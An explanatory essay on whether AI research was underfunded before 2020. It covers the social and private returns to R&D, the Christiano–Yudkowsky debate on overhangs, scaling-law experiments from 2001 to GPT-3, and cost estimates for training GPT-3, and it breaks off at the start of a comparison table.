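# Was AI research underfunded before 2020? The evidence from costs, records, forecasts and markets

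## What underinvestment means and why it is disputed

Between 2020 and 2023, computer programs that write text went from a research curiosity to a mass-market product. Much of what they needed already existed by early 2020. The basic design dated from 2017, and researchers had published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as the model grows. Some writers conclude that AI research received too little money before 2020, and that the results published by then justified far more spending than anyone committed.

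That conclusion conflates four claims. The first and broadest is that AI as a whole had too small a budget. The second is that too little of the budget went into making language models larger. The third is that this was a mistake given what people knew at the time. The fourth, the catch-up claim, is that the gains of 2020–2023 came mostly from opportunities that had been left unused. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a field can have plenty of money and spend it on the wrong things, and a funder can miss a very profitable opportunity without having made a mistake.

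### The technology

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written out by a programmer. Training starts with random parameters. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times with further batches of examples.

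A language model is a program, nowadays a neural network, that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text given everything before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its error, or loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss on a single token is 2.30 if the model gave it a 10% chance and 0.69 if the model gave it a 50% chance.

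In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The leading designs before it processed text one token at a time, so each step had to wait for the previous one. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once, and an operation called attention computes how heavily to weight the other tokens when processing each one. This parallel processing suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. The transformer therefore made it much easier to use extra hardware to train larger models.

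Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict tokens across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the next token is the right answer. Post-training, which is cheaper, then teaches the model to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Pretraining is awkward to fund because most of the money is spent before anyone can see what the finished model does.

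Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A transformer needs roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing that number by the speed of the chips and multiplying by the price of running them gives the cost of the computation, which is why compute is so prominent in arguments about money.

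Those were the dimensions of GPT-3, which the San Francisco company OpenAI announced in May 2020. Its predecessor GPT-2, from February 2019, had a very similar design but less than a hundredth of the parameters. ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 further trained for conversation, opened to the public on 30 November 2022.

### Four meanings of too little

Underinvestment on the information of the time means spending less than was justified by the returns decision-makers could then have expected. Underinvestment in hindsight means spending less than the actual returns would have justified. Almost anything that turned out well will seem underfunded in hindsight. Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals that each cost $5 million and have a 0.5% chance of yielding $1 billion, and nobody can tell them apart. Funding them all costs $1 billion and yields $1 billion on average, so a funder who rejects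 them all loses nothing on average. Yet any proposal that succeeds returns 200 times its cost, and the failure to fund it sooner will then look absurd.

Misallocation means that a field had enough money in total but put too little into the line of work that turned out to succeed. Some rough figures show why the distinction matters for language models. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, guessed in September 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript from the same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a writer on AI risk since the early 2000s, put the cost of training GPT-3 at $12 million. That is about 0.12 per cent of Christiano's annual figure. A shortage of money in the field as a whole can hardly have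 been an obstacle to the training run, but these figures don't show whether the people who controlled the money believed in it.

An overhang is a gap between what available money, hardware and knowledge could achieve and what anyone has yet built with them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the debate, illustrates the idea with a company that keeps designing better products but has never set up a sales department. When it does, sales immediately jump from almost nothing to millions of units. An overhang does not imply that anyone judged badly. For example, if chips get cheaper because people buy them for video games, an overhang for AI builds up.

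### Private and social returns

Economists distinguish the private return on research, which goes to its funder, from the social return, which also counts the gains and losses of everyone else, including customers and imitators. The social return appears to be very high almost everywhere.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, reach this result with a thought experiment. Imagine that the United States stops all research and development for one year and then takes up exactly the same projects where it left off. It saves a year's spending, about 2.7% of GDP. In exchange it arrives at every later level of productivity a year late, and so is about 1.8% poorer in each future year than it would have been. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of one year's GDP. The ratio of benefit to cost is

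(g / r) / (x / y) = 0.36 / 0.027 ≈ 13.3

where g is the growth rate, r the discount rate and x / y the share of GDP that goes to research. A dollar of research on this reckoning returns about $13 to the economy.

The figure is generous because it attributes all productivity growth to research spending. New ideas often have no effect until someone buys new machines to use them, and when Jones and Summers add that investment to the cost, the ratio falls to between 4.0 and 5.3. If they assume a twenty-year delay between research and payoff, the ratio is 4.9. Their conservative estimate is about $5 per dollar, but they think that accounting for better health and for errors in measuring inflation could raise it to $10 or even $20.

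These figures are averages, so a funder can't tell from them what one more dollar would do. Studies of individual firms come closer to measuring that. One company's research helps others by giving them ideas and hurts them by taking their customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated these effects in data on US firms by measuring how close the firms were in technology and, separately, in the markets they served. It used changes in research tax incentives to identify cause and effect. The benefit from shared ideas outweighed the lost business, and the social return was at least twice the private one. Using data up to 2015, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) estimated the social return on additional research at 57.7%, about four times the private return of 13.6%.

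Innovators keep little of the value they create because others copy them and competition passes the savings on to buyers. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, concluded that producers captured a minuscule fraction of the social returns to technological advance between 1948 and 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives his estimate as about 2.2% of the total surplus.

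By this standard nearly all research is underfunded, battery chemistry as much as AI. Anyone who says AI in particular was underfunded must therefore mean something more. They might mean that the gap between social and private returns was wider in AI than elsewhere, so governments or philanthropists should have stepped in. Or they might mean that the private return was also large, and profit-seeking companies missed the chance to profit. The second claim is more surprising and needs better evidence, because companies are supposed to be good at finding profitable investments.

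Jones and Summers also observe that funders are poor at picking winners. They cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm whose partners' first scores for new companies had almost no relation to how the companies later did. If nobody can rank projects in advance, the next project is probably about as good as the average one, which is a reason to increase research funding generally. It is an equally strong reason to doubt that someone should have singled out language models.

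### An example with assumed numbers

Take a single training run that costs $5 million and would be worth $1 billion if it worked. The run is worth trying if the chance of success, p, satisfies

p × $1,000 million > $5 million

that is, if p exceeds 0.5%. Now suppose that rivals copy the result and the funder keeps only a tenth of the payoff. The gain to the funder is $100 million, and p has to exceed 5%. With Nordhaus's 2.2% in place of the tenth, the funder keeps $22 million and needs a chance of about 23%.

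Any run with a chance of success between 0.5% and 5% is worth funding for society, but not for a funder who keeps only a tenth of the benefit. A company that turned down such a run at 3% acted in its shareholders' interest. Because companies can copy each other's results, each also has a reason to wait for another to pay for the experiment.

Later costs make the difference larger. Suppose a successful run needs another $200 million of development before it earns anything. Society would still gain $800 million, so the threshold rises only from 0.5% to about 0.6%. But the funder who keeps $100 million would now lose money even if success were certain.

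The answer therefore depends on p and on the share of the payoff the funder could expect to keep. Financial records don't show either, and neither can be inferred from the enormous payoff that followed. Evidence about what people believed before 2020 and how long rivals took to copy a result can at least narrow the range of plausible values.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the efficient-market argument

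There is a general reason to doubt that large opportunities go unused, which is that if investing a few million dollars would return a billion, someone should already have done it. Economists apply this reasoning to share prices, and Christiano applied it to AI. In a 2018 essay, he argued that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile six months earlier to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world, and to collect the profits in between. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes the same argument about overhangs. Companies care about how good their products are, so they make any trivial change that would improve a product tenfold, and no overhang has time to build up.

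Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this at length in September 2021. They mainly discussed how abruptly AI would transform the world, but much of their disagreement was about investors.

Christiano accepted that sudden jumps occur, but held that they occur where few people have invested and grow rarer as a field turns into an industry. His example was the board game Go. Programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015, with individual programmers doing much of the work. Then the Google subsidiary DeepMind put a large team and a lot of computing power on the problem. Christiano first estimated that its programs had ended up about five years ahead of the old trend, then raised this to about ten. He took the jump as a measure of how little anyone had spent on Go before. By 2021, deep learning looked to him like an industry, with tens of billions of dollars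 coming in and a roadmap that more and more people understood.

As a rough test, he also wrote that he would be surprised by research worth far more than it cost, but not by a tenfold return in a case picked because it had worked. The imaginary run above returns two hundred times its cost.

Yudkowsky thought this gave the world too much credit. The Chinese property company Evergrande was shaking financial markets during the debate, and he had been reading about its troubles for weeks. He said markets had been late to price in Covid and the mortgage crisis too. Those markets have many traders and low barriers to entry, while AI has far fewer participants and far higher barriers, so he saw no reason why wise investors should have made its progress smooth. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen only 1.5% over the weekend, after falling 2.5% in the two weeks before. Yudkowsky answered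 that a move of that size was close to noise, and that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande.

He also gave a more specific account of where the money comes from. He said a slightly worse system often doesn't produce the exciting result that persuades a board to put $100 million into scaling. In this account, investors respond to demonstrations rather than working out in advance what one would be worth.

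Some of Yudkowsky's other examples are less relevant to language models. He mentioned that nobody had built new cities with fenced roads for driverless cars that were 99% reliable, and he complained that vaccine technology was being used too slowly. In both cases, regulators and planners limit companies' ability to profit from the technology. A company that wanted to train a larger text predictor in 2018 faced few such barriers. Carl Shulman, a researcher who mostly sided with Christiano, observed in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that the internals of software development are almost entirely unregulated. So if companies passed over a good bet on language models, they did so by choice, and the reason must be what they believed or how much of the gain they expected to keep.

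### Why idle gains fit both views

A large unexploited opportunity before 2020 would not settle the matter in Yudkowsky's favour, as Shulman's remarks show. He said that growth and AI progress have always included "a normal rate of insanity and screwups", and one of his examples was the failure over the previous decade to rush neural network scaling to the limit of what money could buy. A trend line fitted to the past already includes the effects of such failures. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, similarly asked Yudkowsky whether extrapolating a trend doesn't automatically account for the world's inadequacy.

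In Christiano's account, few people were spending much on large language models in 2018, so gains were cheap, and investment rose once the results came in. In Yudkowsky's account, the results were already available, but the people with money overlooked them. Both accounts predict cheap gains around 2020.

Whether Christiano's rule allows for large unexploited gains depends on how the field is defined. AI as a whole was already an industry worth billions of dollars a year, where such gains should be rare under the rule. Scaling language models was a small part of that industry, where the rule allows them. Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive system might come from an obscure part of a rich industry, where one company could spend a billion dollars before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano's view is supposed to rule this out, and he accepted that as a prediction once someone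 had made the terms precise. Before 2020, though, the field could have been defined either way, so the rule was compatible with both outcomes, and the one that occurred is only weak evidence for it.

Evidence on timing would better distinguish the two views. If companies with ample money understood the scaling results and still did nothing for years, that would favour Yudkowsky. It would favour Christiano if the results were thin before 2020 and rivals acted within a year or so of seeing good ones. Christiano's view also implies that cheap, enormous improvements should become scarce as spending grows, so a run of hundredfold returns in a crowded, well-funded field would count heavily against it.

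Shulman named a different sign that would move him towards Yudkowsky's view: a huge kink in the graphs of model error on tasks such as programming or competition mathematics, caused by a single discovery with far more effect than the transformer had. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were more likely on his own view, but did not promise any in the next three years. Such a kink would be evidence about discoveries, and only indirectly about investors. Christiano guessed that an older type of network, with continued tuning, lagged only about threefold behind the transformer at modelling language. If that is right, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 owed more to spending than to the transformer, invented in 2017, and it is harder to avoid asking why nobody spent the money sooner.

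Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was noticeable evidence for the views of Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, because both had expected scaling to work, but he doubted that its success would last. On figures he and Shulman agreed, ten times the money and two years of better methods should give a successor about 30 times the effective training effort of GPT-3. He would not have been very surprised if that model did well on benchmarks but seemed hardly smarter in conversation. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was plainly better on benchmarks and in conversation. This supports Christiano's trust in trend lines but makes his trust in investors harder to defend, because a more reliable trend should have been easier to act on before 2020. However, the trend lines only predicted a model's error, and a company deciding whether to pay for a training run also had to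 guess how much revenue a lower error would bring.

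## Experiments on scale published by early 2020

The scaling laws of January 2020 followed a line of experiments going back at least to 2001. Researchers differed in what they scaled up and how far, and they found that error fell at very different rates. A funder's reasonable expectations for a larger language model would have depended on these details.

### Power laws

Most of the results take the form of a power law:

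L = (k / x)^α

Here L is a model's error, x is the amount of data, parameters or compute, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Multiplying x by a given factor always reduces the error by the same proportion. If α is 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data, and if α is 0.1, it takes about a thousand times as much. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the relation is a straight line with slope −α, which is easy to extend to larger values of x.

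Under such a law, performance keeps improving as spending grows, but each further improvement costs more. Raising a budget from $1,000 to $10,000 takes an extra $9,000, and raising it from there to $100,000 takes another $90,000 for the same percentage improvement. The law appeals to funders because small models are cheap to train, and extending the line through their results gives a forecast for a large one.

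Some researchers instead report a logarithmic trend, in which each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points to a score. The two trends can be hard to tell apart over only a few tenfold increases.

### Text in 2001 and images in 2017

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, described work at Microsoft Research that began with a plan for a better grammar checker. Before inventing new algorithms, they tried training existing ones on more text. The task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies the answers for free, because its writer has already chosen the right word.

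In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill tested how more training text affected a program's ability to choose between commonly confused words. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used on this problem, and trained four simple algorithms on larger and larger portions. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the corpus size and was still rising at a billion words. In one comparison, going from a million words to a billion cut the error rate on "among" and "between" from 18% to 10%, and on "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%. They suggested that the field reconsider how it split time and money between developing algorithms and collecting text. People now make a larger version of this misallocation argument about language models.

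They also saw that the result might not apply widely, because few problems come with the correct answers already supplied. When they let the algorithms label new text themselves, accuracy rose for a while and then fell. Language modelling avoids this difficulty because it needs no labels. But an experiment on confusable words gave no reason to think that a program trained to predict text would learn to do anything else.

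Sixteen years later, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues pointed to a similar imbalance in computer vision in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). Computing power and network size had grown for five years, while the standard training set had stayed at about a million images. They used a Google collection of 300 million images labelled by software, with about a fifth of the labels wrong. They trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, then adapted each network to tasks such as locating objects in photographs.

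Performance rose logarithmically with the number of images. With the full collection, a standard score for locating objects rose from 34.3 to 36.7, a small gain from about 250 times as many images. Sun and colleagues called the improvements modest. They thought their figures understated the effect because training, which took two months on 50 GPUs, was stopped less than halfway through the planned schedule. Larger networks also gained more from the extra images than smaller ones did. An earlier group had seen no further benefit at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks had been too small. A funder could have taken these results as a reason to pay for scale or to look for something cheaper.

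### Baidu's measurements in four fields

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu reported a much broader set of measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. For each task, they trained a leading network on a small fraction of the data, often about a thousandth, and then repeatedly doubled the amount. At each step they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error. The project used roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields they tested, once a model had enough data to do better than guessing, its error followed a power law in the amount of data.

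| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first choice | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Language modelling by character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling by word | Loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents and assumes that the line continues that far. The tasks use different measures of error, but this doesn't explain the gap, because image classification has an exponent of 0.35 when measured by loss. Existing theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1 and could not explain any of these.

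The ranking counts against the view that the evidence of 2017 called for huge language models. Language had the flattest lines of the four fields, and Hestness and colleagues remarked that language models would need far more data to improve much. A company with money to spend on scale would have found speech and images more attractive, and could have used lower error rates there directly in products.

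Their finding that better designs lowered the whole line without making it steeper favours scale more clearly. Two different kinds of network for modelling words had almost the same slope, and changing the optimisation method for character models shifted the error by about 5% without altering the slope. They therefore presented data and computing power as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, where progress often depended on unreliable flashes of insight.

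None of their language models was a transformer. The word models were trained on at most 40% of a collection of about a billion words. The biggest models often ran out of GPU memory, the longest runs took six weeks, and some large models had errors above the line until the team retuned them. The team also expected every line to flatten eventually, at a level of error that more data can't reduce, though they had not reached that level on any real task.

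### A forecast from small models

The Baidu team had to search for the best model at every size, including the largest and most expensive. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, which appeared that September, offered a way to avoid this. They fixed in advance how a model should grow and fitted one formula to model size and data together. Leaving out a correction for models too small to beat guessing, it is

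error ≈ a·n^−α + b·m^−β + c

where n is the number of training examples, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that remains however large both become. The other letters are fitted constants. The formula shows why it is wasteful to enlarge only one of the two. When data is scarce the first term dominates, and a bigger model barely changes the total.

They tested it on six image collections and three text collections. On the main image and text sets, they fitted it to models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the errors at larger sizes with an average relative error under 5%. A cautious investor would want this kind of tool, since it could predict the result of an expensive run from a few cheap ones. However, their largest text model had 41 million parameters and learned from 100 million words. GPT-2, released seven months earlier, had more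 than thirty times as many parameters.

### Kaplan's law for compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, carried the method to transformers of that size. At OpenAI, they trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found three power laws for the loss:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

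L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. D is the number of tokens. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Each law holds when the other quantities do not limit the model's performance. The compute law spans eight orders of magnitude and describes the efficient frontier, which is the lowest loss achievable with each amount of compute when the model is the best size for it.

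Compute matters most here because money buys it directly. A funder could use the third law to work out how much each extra dollar of computing would lower the loss. With the number of parameters fixed, a fortyfold change in the network's proportions had only a slight effect on the loss. The loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell in parallel with the loss on web text. Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a funder with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only twice the data. DeepMind researchers corrected this advice in 2022, when they found that data should grow about as fast as the model.

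The exponent of 0.05 is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by

10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89

which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and if GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10^21, a rough estimate, the step between them was 163-fold:

163^−0.05 ≈ 0.78

For two models on the efficient frontier, that is a cut in loss of about 22%. Suppose the smaller model typically gives the correct token a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30. The larger model would have a loss of about 1.78 and typically give the correct token a probability of about 17%. Few boards would spend millions of dollars on that improvement for its own sake.

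### Lower loss and usefulness

It was also uncertain whether the line would continue. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas eventually contradict each other. If compute is allocated as they recommended, data grows so slowly that the law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, but said that either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so someone planning a run of that size in January 2020 was already within the range where the laws might fail. No theory explained the laws, so there was no principled way to tell how far to trust them.

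Even a correct forecast of the loss would not have shown what the model could do. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a comma counts as much as the answer to a sum. A 22% cut could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a large improvement on the few tokens that require knowledge or reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They compared the falling loss to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but doesn't show which inventions produced it.

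None of these experiments measured what customers would pay. In speech recognition, the error rate is close to what a customer cares about, so a manager could estimate the value of lowering it. In 2019, no comparable product depended on how well a general language model predicted web pages. The scaling laws also didn't provide two estimates that a business plan needed: what abilities a model would gain from lower prediction error (loss), and how much revenue those abilities would bring in.

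### Tasks without special training

The two GPT models provided evidence that models with lower loss are also more capable. At the time, engineers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model, training it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages and, instead of fine-tuning it, presented each task as text for it to continue.

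On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for how well its words matched the correct answers. That equalled or beat three of four comparison systems, without training on the more than 127,000 examples available for the task. Accuracy rose with model size on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. The four models in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%, in order of size.

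A sceptic could have cited the same figures as evidence against scale. The first increase in model size added about six points per doubling, but the last added only about three. GPT-2 answered only 4% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly, and it scored more than 35 points below the best system on CoQA. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, later scored only 1.5 points higher on LAMBADA than a model half its size. One group of researchers took this as a sign that using orders of magnitude more hardware and data was not the way forward.

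GPT-3 tested that judgement. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept almost the same design as GPT-2 and trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The loss stayed close to the power law over a further hundredfold increase in compute. On the Penn Treebank, an old text collection that was not in the training data, GPT-3's loss was about 16% lower than GPT-2's, roughly comparable to the 22% for ideal models.

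The main novelty was few-shot learning. The researchers put solved examples, typically 10 to 100, before the question, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters.

| Test | GPT-2, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions | 4 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

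The LAMBADA result shows that scale was not the only source of improvement. The examples in the prompt indicated that the answer was always a single word, which the model had no other way to determine. With this format, even a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat Turing-NLG, which was six times larger. This better format had been available at little cost. But it made the smallest model almost 20% less accurate, so it only helped models that were large enough.

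A smooth loss curve gives little information about particular abilities, as GPT-3's arithmetic results showed. GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition in the test and 80% of the three-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and fewer than a tenth of harder problems. Fewer than 1% of the three-digit additions turned up in a search of the training text, so memorisation does not explain GPT-3's score. Nobody could have predicted the jump in accuracy from the loss, and a forecast based on the smaller model's scores would have been far too pessimistic.

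GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It could not reverse the letters of a word, and its longer texts sometimes contradicted themselves. But when people were asked whether a person or GPT-3 had written a short news article, they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later accounts differ slightly on how new the ability was. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described it as mostly absent from GPT-2, but *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, credited GPT-2 with some of it. The CoQA score supports the workshop report. GPT-2 had given readers real but weak evidence of what larger models would do.

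### The case for spending at three dates

At the end of 2017, a careful reader could have made a good case for larger datasets and more computing in speech and vision. For language, the evidence justified a cheaper project, such as repeating Baidu's measurements with transformers and ten times the data, but not a training run costing millions of dollars. Language had the lowest measured returns of the four fields, and none of these experiments had shown that better prediction would bring general skills. The scaling hypothesis is the belief that making simple networks much larger is enough to produce broad new abilities. Someone who already held it might have given a multimillion-dollar language run the 0.5% chance of success that made the earlier imaginary run worthwhile for society, but the experiments gave a sceptic little reason to agree.

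By early 2019, GPT-2 could attempt many tasks without special training, and it was still improving with size. This made a chance of success well above 0.5% easy to defend, though a company that expected to keep only a tenth of the value needed a 5% chance, which was more debatable. The sensible plan was to train a model ten times larger and look at the results before deciding on the next step. This approach loses little if the trend breaks, so the evidence of 2019 is a poor argument for having spent a hundred times more all at once.

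OpenAI made two such tenfold steps in size in the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. That is about as fast as a cautious plan would have allowed, so GPT-3 itself is hard to call late given what was known in 2019. OpenAI also knew the scaling-law results before outsiders could read them, because several people, including Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, worked on both the scaling laws and GPT-3.

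In mid-2020 the technical case for another large increase in scale was strong. The law for compute had held over a further hundredfold range, and models had gained useful abilities as their loss fell. The commercial case was incomplete. Brown and colleagues warned that models of this size were expensive and inconvenient to run, and they expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually hit limits. One remedy they proposed was to learn the model's objective from people, as the post-training behind ChatGPT later did. Still, a company with a large computing budget now had good grounds for a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, even if it expected to keep only a small part of the value. Because those grounds became public only in 2020, they don't show that anyone had misjudged the evidence in earlier years.

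## Cost accounts of language-model training runs

Training GPT-3 probably cost less than the tens of millions of dollars that the evidence available in mid-2020 could justify spending. Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders estimate it from the amount of computation and the price of chips. Estimates for GPT-3 range from about $2 million to $12 million, mainly because people disagree about which chip price to use.

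### From operations to dollars

The basic calculation has two steps:

chip-hours = training compute / (effective chip speed × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The effective speed is what a chip sustains during training. It is well below the maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 graphics processors from the American company Nvidia, which can reach 125 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in the number format that suits them best. A common assumption for GPT-3 is 28 teraFLOP/s, or 22% of the maximum. That gives

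3.14 × 10^23 / (28 × 10^12) ≈ 1.12 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 3.1 million chip-hours

A single V100 would have needed about 355 years to complete the run. At $1.50 an hour, a low price for a long cloud rental, the run cost about $4.7 million. Halving the assumed speed or doubling the assumed price would double that estimate. Yudkowsky's figure of $12 million implies a price of nearly $4 an hour at the same speed.

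Cloud prices include the cloud company's profit. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, therefore treats them as an upper bound on the cost of a training run, especially the prices for renting without a long commitment. A developer that owns its chips pays less per hour, but estimating how much less requires a model of how chips lose value.

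### The cost of owning the chips

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, built such a model. They charge each run for the value its hardware loses while the run lasts. Chips lose value because better ones keep appearing, and Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value from one year to the next. Their formula is

cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

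where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the annual rate at which the chip is losing value when training starts.

The paper's inputs can be used to estimate the hardware cost of training GPT-3. A V100, the chip used for the training, sold for $11,458 in 2018. The rest of the server added about 69% to that, and the network connecting the servers added 23% to the combined price, for a total of about $24,000 per chip. By early 2020 the hardware was worth about $14,000 per chip and was losing about 50 cents of value per chip each hour. Over the 3.1 million chip-hours of training, that comes to $1.6 million. Epoch AI, whose cost table uses this approach and adds electricity, lists GPT-3 at $2 million in 2023 prices.

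Cloud prices gave estimates about twice as high on average as the ownership method. To check which method was more accurate, Cottier and colleagues looked for models with known costs and found two. Meta's team reported paying about $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, to train OPT-175B, its 2022 replica of GPT-3. The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the ownership method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a multilingual model of similar size partly funded by a French public grant, the implied cost of the final run was $1.2 million, which fell between the two estimates for that model and was closer to the ownership one. Two cases aren't conclusive, but they suggest that $2 million for GPT-3 is more likely to be too low than too high. The stated 90% range for models trained on graphics processors is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $0.6 million to $8 million for GPT-3.

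The ownership method also assumes that the chips have other work before and after the run. If a cluster stands idle half the time, the loss of value per useful hour doubles. Someone also has to buy the cluster first. Finishing 3.1 million chip-hours in two weeks takes about 9,300 chips, which cost about $220 million at $24,000 each. Spreading the work over three months reduces this to about 1,400 chips and $34 million. The gap between the hardware's purchase price and the value used up in training was even wider for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate these at $800 million and $40 million.

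A company with data centres full of chips could therefore train GPT-3 for a few million dollars. Others had to rent chips or find a partner, as OpenAI did when it used a cluster that Microsoft provided.

### Costs outside the final run

These figures cover only the final training run. Before it, a team trains smaller models, tests settings and restarts failed runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total computing for a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

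Cottier and colleagues had only a few cases from which to estimate the cost of a model's whole development. The smaller published versions of GPT-3 took 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 14% as much as the main run, and this excludes all failed runs and unpublished tests. About 63% of BLOOM's computing went into smaller models. The OPT team put its total cost at roughly twice that of its largest run. For GPT-3, Cottier and colleagues estimate a hardware cost of $4 million over the whole development.

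Staff were the other large expense. The estimate for GPT-3 counts 25 contributors, and the staff-cost calculation assumes that a typical contributor gave about a fifth of their working time and earned about $330,000 a year, including shares. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in this detail, staff accounted for 29–49% of the total and hardware for 47–64%. If GPT-3's hardware share was within that range, $4 million of hardware implies a total of about $6–9 million. The pay figures are least reliable for a young company like OpenAI, whose shares were hard to value. The total excludes data-centre buildings, the cost of acquiring training text, the wages of operations staff and interest on loans.

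Multiplying Yudkowsky's $12 million by four, the top of the range for development, gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate of $48 million for computing alone.

Even that number includes only work that led to GPT-3. Laboratories also pay for projects that lead nowhere, and they can't tell in advance which those will be. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. In that period it trained GPT-4.5, probably using between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months. At the highest value for every input, including $3 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the year's research computing. Someone who had decided in 2018 to fund promising ideas in AI would likewise have paid for many projects besides the one that became GPT-3.

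### Six language models and a translation system

Epoch AI's data allow a comparison of the training costs of GPT-3 and earlier language models. The costs are in 2023 prices and cover only each model's final training run.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | No estimate |
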